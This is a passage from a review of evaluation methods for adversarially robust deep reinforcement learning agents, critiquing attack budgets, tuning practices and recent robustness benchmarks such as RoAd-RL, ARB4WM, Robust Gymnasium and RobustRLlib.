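Venkatesh and colleagues' cart-pole experiment contains a similar imbalance. They tested their pessimistic agent every 5,000 steps and kept the version with the best score without an attack. In one of five runs, the score fell from 500 after 5,000 steps to 313 after 10,000, so they used the earlier version. They describe no such selection for PB-GT, which trained for a fixed 40,000 steps and scored only 128 without an attack in one run. This difference may explain some of PB-GT's poor results, but it doesn't affect their main conclusion, because the maximin rule also worked on the ordinary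 DQN agent with no further training.

### A test that everyone knows in advance

Researchers train SA-PPO and SA-DDPG agents at exactly the budget they later use to test them. To choose κ in 2021, Zhang's group trained 21 agents for each value and kept the value whose median agent had the highest reward under its worst attack. This is like choosing an image classifier's settings on the test set. The resulting agent may be suited to these attacks at this budget but weak against slightly different attacks or budgets.

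A defence's advantage over an undefended agent can hold across budgets. When Zhang and colleagues attacked SA-PPO at several budgets in 2020, its lowest reward was higher than vanilla PPO's at each one. The ranking of defences against each other is less stable. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests on Pong, SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN tied at a budget of 1/255, but only RADIAL-DQN still won at 5/255. Venkatesh and colleagues' cart-pole rule lost most of its score when the budget for attacks on the pole's sensors doubled, and scored only 9 out of 500 when the budget tripled.

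The same problem arises with new attacks. The κ chosen for SA-PPO on Ant gave the highest reward under the worst attack available in early 2021, but it did not protect the agent from PA-AD, which appeared later that year.

### What to hold fixed and what to retune

Settings that define the problem should be the same for every method. These include the task, the simulator version, the episode length, what the attacker knows and the physical size of the perturbation. Physical size needs more care than it gets, because the scaling behind a budget can differ between groups. Publishing the scaling along with the budget would fix this. Testing at half and at twice the usual budget would also show whether a defence works only at the size it was trained for.

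Other settings, such as learning rates, penalty weights and the bonus for varied actions, belong to the method. Each method, including vanilla PPO, should get equal tuning effort, with the same number of trials and the same rule for choosing among them, as the Humanoid example shows. Researchers could tune on one group of attacks and report results on attacks not used for tuning. For training length, the clearest solution is to report scores both at an equal number of steps and after each method has stopped improving. To isolate the effect of a new component, researchers can still run the method once with everything else unchanged, as long as this is not the only comparison.

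Researchers should never reuse an attack's settings from one agent on another. An attacker's learning rate that works on a vanilla agent may fail on a defended one, and the failure then looks like robustness. Each agent should get its own search, with as many attackers as its rivals face and with attackers designed for its defence. The attacker's reward may also need to change. In four of the five cart-pole runs against the pessimistic agent, the usual learned attacker never ended an episode during training, so it had nothing to learn from. Venkatesh and colleagues then rewarded the attacker for tilting the pole and moving the cart off centre. In the fifth run, the pessimistic agent scored a perfect 500 against the first attacker and 100 against the second.

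## Retests and shared benchmarks, 2023 to 2026

Most tests of defended agents use the kind of perturbation the agents were trained to resist, a small separate change to each pixel or sensor reading. Since 2023, researchers have also tried other kinds, and several groups have published shared suites that run many agents through the same tests.

### Ordinary changes to the image

Training an Atari agent at a budget of 1/255 exposes it to changes of at most one grey level per pixel. Making a frame 5% brighter raises a pixel of brightness 200 by ten grey levels, which is far outside that budget, although the correct move stays the same.

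In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023), Korkmaz tested Atari agents on such changes, including altered brightness and contrast, blur, and slight rotations. An attacker can make them without access to the network. Agents trained to be robust, including SA-DQN and RADIAL agents, remained sensitive to these changes, and vanilla agents were often less affected. This is consistent with the earlier results, because the training penalties and output bounds apply only inside the box, but it means that robustness inside the box is poor evidence of robustness in general.

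The size of a pixel change is also a poor guide to the harm it does. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a camera-based robot policy that had learned from demonstrations to put a battery into a computer mouse. They measured performance by how closely the robot's joints followed a recorded demonstration. The strongest blur changed the image by only 13% but cut performance to a third of normal. The strongest brightness change altered the same frames about seven times as much but barely reduced performance, so a budget measured in pixels would wrongly rank it as the greater threat.

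### 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence

The defences in earlier sections mostly change how an agent trains. Others clean up each observation before an already trained agent sees it. *RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) uses a software library to compare several of these observation-cleaning defences. The library passes every observation through an attack, then a defence, and then to the agent.

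They trained DQN, PPO and SAC on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft using eight readings, and on a highway driving task with 25 readings. They tested each of the six agents with no attack and under FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which alters only the few most influential readings. They used eight defence settings, including no defence, for a total of 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 combinations. Each combination ran for 600 episodes, spread over five perturbation budgets from 0 to 0.05.

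The reported score is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the same area for the agent with no attack and no defence. A score of 1 means no loss on average over the budgets. This average can hide a collapse at the largest budget. For example, an agent that keeps 100%, 95%, 90%, 60% and 10% of its return at budgets of 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05 scores 0.59.

| Agent and attack | No defence | Average of last three observations | Added noise | Rounding to 4 bits | Outlier clipping | Attack detector |
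|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander DQN, FGSM | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.728 | 0.547 | −0.453 | −2.018 |
| LunarLander DQN, PGD | 0.848 | 0.871 | 0.804 | 0.429 | −0.467 | −2.019 |
| LunarLander SAC, PGD | 0.590 | 0.752 | 0.556 | 0.346 | −0.846 | −0.634 |
| Highway DQN, FGSM | 0.969 | 0.964 | 0.965 | 0.933 | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| Highway SAC, FGSM | 1.002 | 0.541 | 1.001 | 0.987 | 0.318 | 0.153 |

The best result for a defence came from SAC on LunarLander under PGD, where averaging the last three observations raised the score from 0.590 to 0.752, recovering about 40% of the loss. The same defence helped DQN very little. On the highway, FGSM did no damage to the SAC agent, but averaging cut its score by almost half. In their abstract, Mohan and colleagues describe this kind of smoothing as consistently strong, which fits the LunarLander results better than the highway results. Averaging weakens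 a perturbation that changes from step to step, but it also makes the agent react to where things were about one step ago, and some agents tolerate that delay badly.

The detector hurt performance far more than any attack did. It replaces readings that differ too much from recent ones with the last observation it accepted. DQN's score on LunarLander, where returns can be negative, was about −2.02 under all three attacks, so the detector itself must have caused the low score. A spacecraft's readings change constantly as it falls, so the detector may well have flagged ordinary motion as an attack and left the agent acting on an old observation.

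The PPO results are hard to use. On LunarLander, PPO's best average reward in training was 122.5, compared with 273.4 for DQN, and its scores under attack were between 1.28 and 1.47. Mohan and colleagues warn against reading these scores as robustness, since small perturbations can accidentally help an agent that already plays badly. On the highway, PPO scored exactly 1.000 under every attack with every defence they list, and they don't explain why. An agent that takes the same action whatever it observes would produce the same pattern, much like "always stay" in the three-state example from the SA-MDP paper.

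There are also signs that the attacks could have been stronger. FGSM hurt DQN on LunarLander more than PGD did, and Mohan and colleagues conclude that one gradient step is enough to change the action. But their PGD takes ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, as in the standard Atari test of 2020, so it may have used less of its budget than FGSM did.

The budgets differ between agents too. For DQN the limit applies to each reading, while for agents with continuous actions, such as SAC, it applies to the total (Euclidean) size of the change. With 25 readings, a limit of 0.05 on each allows a total change of up to 0.25, five times what the attacker had against SAC. This may partly explain why SAC looked so robust on the highway.

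All three attacks use gradients, target only the current action, and compute the perturbation from the agent alone, ignoring the defence. None of the agents had adversarial training, and all used the default hyperparameters of Stable-Baselines3, a popular library of reinforcement learning algorithms. Each algorithm had only one trained agent per task, so some of the differences could also be due to luck in training. The results are a good reason to test any observation filter without an attack first, but they can't be used to rank SA-PPO, RADIAL or ATLA.

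### Attacks on agents with a world model

An attacker who knows about a filter can design the perturbation to survive it. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) includes such attacks in a benchmark for agents that learn a world model. (This Zhang did not work on the SA-MDP.) Such an agent learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions, and trains its policy largely on imagined experience. It updates an internal memory with each new image and chooses actions based on that memory, so a perturbed image can affect later decisions as well as the current one.

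The group tested four agents, Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro, on ten tasks with a robot arm and ten movement and balance tasks. It used FGSM and ten-step PGD with five different aims:

- change the distribution of actions as much as possible,
- make the actions more random,
- lower the critic's estimate of the value,
- push the memory away from what it would have been with the true image, or
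- widen the gap between what the memory predicted and what the image shows.

On the movement and balance tasks, where the full score is 1, R2-Dreamer's score averaged over several budgets was 0.819 under random noise and between 0.350 and 0.421 under the five attacks. Across the 80 pairs of agent and task, attacks aimed at lowering the value estimate were the most damaging in 32 pairs, and those aimed at making the actions more random were the most damaging in 28. The two aims that target the memory directly were the most damaging in only four pairs each.

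The value attack's success is surprising because attacks on PPO's value function had been weak. It may have worked because the policy and the critic read the same memory, so an image that misleads one often misleads the other. This is more likely than the explanation from Zhang and colleagues, who point out that these agents use value estimates to judge imagined futures. The agents do that during training, but the attack comes afterwards, when the policy acts without using the critic.

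The benchmark also varies the timing of the attack. The table gives R2-Dreamer's average score on four movement and balance tasks under the attack that widens the gap between prediction and image.

| Frames attacked | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 0.607 |
| First half of the episode | 0.763 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.826 |
| Every second frame | 0.804 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.959 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.964 |

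Attacks in the first half did more harm than attacks in the second half, although both altered the same number of frames. The group attributes this to early errors staying in the agent's memory. However, an early error can also leave the robot in a bad position, which would also hurt an agent without memory, and the benchmark has no such agent for comparison.

The results for every fourth frame look reassuring, but they cover only attacks at fixed intervals. An attacker who chooses when to attack, as Kos and Song did on Pong, could probably do much more harm.

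The group then tried three simple defences: JPEG compression, a median filter that smooths the image, and added noise. Compression and the filter recovered part of the lost score when the attacker ignored them, but much of this benefit disappeared when the attacker accounted for them by following gradients through the defence or an approximation of it. The defences helped least on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, perhaps because they also blur the thin pole the agent needs to see. RoAd-RL's best result was also measured against an attacker who ignored the defence, so it too may overstate the protection.

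The group trained all four agents with the hyperparameters of R2-Dreamer, which was the most robust on average. These settings did not obviously handicap the other agents, since the original Dreamer scored slightly higher than R2-Dreamer on the movement and balance tasks when neither was attacked (943 against 929 out of 1,000). But settings that give an agent a good score without an attack may not make it as robust as it could be, and the group did not tune each agent separately.

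The published averages also count random noise as a sixth attack, which raises R2-Dreamer's average on the robot-arm tasks from 0.560 to 0.612. None of the four agents was designed to resist attacks, so the ranking compares image-based learning methods rather than defences.

### Large suites with few attacks on observations

Other suites cover a wider range of disturbances. The oldest, the Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite (RRLS) of 2024, has six MuJoCo tasks and mainly tests whether agents cope with changed physics. According to Chen and colleagues, its baselines include four robust algorithms. An agent can do well on tests of changed physics and still be easy to mislead with false observations, because its observations in these tests are accurate.

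*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) has more than 60 tasks, including ones with robot arms, humanoid robots and teams of agents. Users can disturb the observed state, the observed reward, the action or the environment, at every step or only occasionally. They can also choose whether the disturbance is present during training or appears only in testing, which is usually harder for the agent. PPO's reward on HalfCheetah fell quickly as random noise on its observations or actions increased, especially when the agent had trained without noise.

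The suite includes ATLA, which was made to handle false sensor readings, but the published comparison tests it on misleading correlations between features of a task. In one task, a robot arm has to open a door whose distance and handle height vary together. In another, it has to lift an object whose position and colour vary together. RSC, a method designed to ignore such correlations, was more robust than ATLA, as one would expect. This result has little bearing on how ATLA handles false sensor readings.

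The group used a large language model to generate adversarial observations. The program gives the model the current state, the current and previous rewards, and a permitted range for the noise, and prompts it for a slightly altered state if the reward has risen. PPO lost more reward on Ant under these attacks than under uniform noise from the same range, and attacks every 100 steps did more harm than attacks every 500.

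Random noise is a weak baseline, though, and Gu and colleagues did not compare the language model with PGD, Robust Sarsa or a learned attacker. The instructions are also confusing, because they call for noise to "disturb the environment and improve the learning algorithm's robustness" rather than for the lowest possible return. The language model has no access to the agent's network and has not been trained on the task, so it is unlikely to be close to the optimal adversary.

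RobustRLlib, from October 2026, focuses on the defences. It collects 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones under a common interface, so users can try many of them on a new task. It includes algorithms for offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data without interacting with the environment. Chen and colleagues trained five agents per method for most of the tests and evaluated them in 273 conditions.

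The main comparison covers 20 algorithms and 220 of these conditions. Scores are scaled so that 0 is usually the score of a random policy and 100 that of an expert or another good reference. The robust algorithms led the standard ones by 10.3 points under the mildest changes and by 5.1 under the strongest. All 220 conditions change the robot's body, the physics or the actions. Gravity, for instance, varies between 0.6 and 1.4 times its normal strength. None alters an observation, so the lead is not evidence that the robust algorithms protect against false observations.

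Part of the lead also comes from the standard algorithms that the robust ones build on. Offline methods that learn to generate possible futures scored 9.8 points above the average standard algorithm, but only 2.5 points above the particular algorithm they extend (95% interval −0.3 to 4.9). Online methods that change how the agent learns, such as ATLA, gained 5.5 points over their own base algorithms (interval 2.8 to 8.3).

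Another 44 conditions on Hopper include disturbed observations. The version of ATLA with memory and the smoothness penalty was the best online method against these, and also against disturbed actions, which it had not trained for. A method's intended purpose therefore does not reliably predict where it works best. When several disturbances occurred together, as they might on a real robot, this ATLA agent's score fell below half its normal value.

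The only adversarial attack on observations in the suite is the maximal action difference attack, at budgets of 0.02 and 0.05. It accounts for four of the 273 conditions, with online and offline agents counted separately. The test is mild because both budgets are smaller than the 0.075 at which ATLA trains on Hopper, and because the smoothness penalty targets the same quantity as the attack. It is also unclear how Chen and colleagues applied the attack to the ATLA agent with memory, since they describe it as needing a network without memory.

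RobustRLlib also reuses settings from earlier work. ATLA keeps its original budgets on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. The library applies Hopper's budget and learning rates to steering a ball through a maze and reaching with a robot arm, although these tasks have little in common with hopping. ATLA also still trains for longer than PPO, which Chen and colleagues justify by pointing out that it had the same extra training in the original results. The extra training therefore still accounts for an unknown part of ATLA's advantage.

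### Why a fixed list of attacks is not enough

| Suite | Tasks | Algorithms tested | Training settings | Attacks on observations | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Gymnasium | More than 60 | 10, including ATLA | Listed for each algorithm | Random noise, language model | Reward curves |
| RoAd-RL | 2 | DQN, PPO and SAC | Library defaults | FGSM, PGD, JSMA | Return averaged over budgets, relative to no attack |
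| ARB4WM | 20 | 4 agents with world models | R2-Dreamer's settings for all | FGSM and PGD with five aims, some aware of the defence | Score averaged over budgets |
| RobustRLlib | 14 | 17 robust, 6 standard | Mostly each method's own | Random noise, maximal action difference | Score on a fixed scale for each task |

None of these suites includes results against SA-RL or PA-AD, the learned attackers that were most effective against earlier defences, although Robust Gymnasium would let a user add either one.

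Mohan and colleagues cite RobustBench, a public ranking of image classifiers, as the kind of benchmark reinforcement learning lacks. RobustBench runs a standard set of attacks that need no tuning for each new classifier. This works fairly well because the attacker can search for a perturbation to one image at a time and succeeds as soon as the label changes.

A fixed list of tests also works for changes in physics. Gravity at 1.4 times normal strength is the same test for every agent, and being hard to attack doesn't make the test easier.

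A learned attacker must be trained anew against each agent, since an attacker that severely degrades one agent's performance may have little effect on another's. If the attacker's training fails, the agent looks robust, which is why the ATLA paper trained at least 100 attackers for each agent it reported.

Applying that protocol to a whole suite would take a great deal of computation. RobustRLlib's main comparison has eight online algorithms with five trained agents each. Training 100 attackers against each of the 40 agents on a single robot would take 4,000 runs. At 2 million steps per attacker, the length Sun and colleagues used for the smaller robots, that comes to 8 billion steps, while training the 40 agents takes about 95 million. Testing only a median agent for each algorithm would reduce the total to 1.6 billion steps, still about 17 times as many as training the agents takes.

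Designers can also tune a defense to a fixed list of attacks. For example, increasing SA-PPO's penalty could raise an agent's score under the maximal action difference attack without guaranteeing protection against an attacker who plans ahead.

A suite could instead standardise the search for attacks. It would set the tasks, the physical size of the perturbations, the number of attackers to train for each agent and the range of settings to try. It could also publish the trained agents, so that other groups could attack them with later methods, and record the lowest reward anyone has confirmed within the rules. SA-PPO's recorded reward on Ant, for example, would have dropped when SA-RL appeared and again when PA-AD did.
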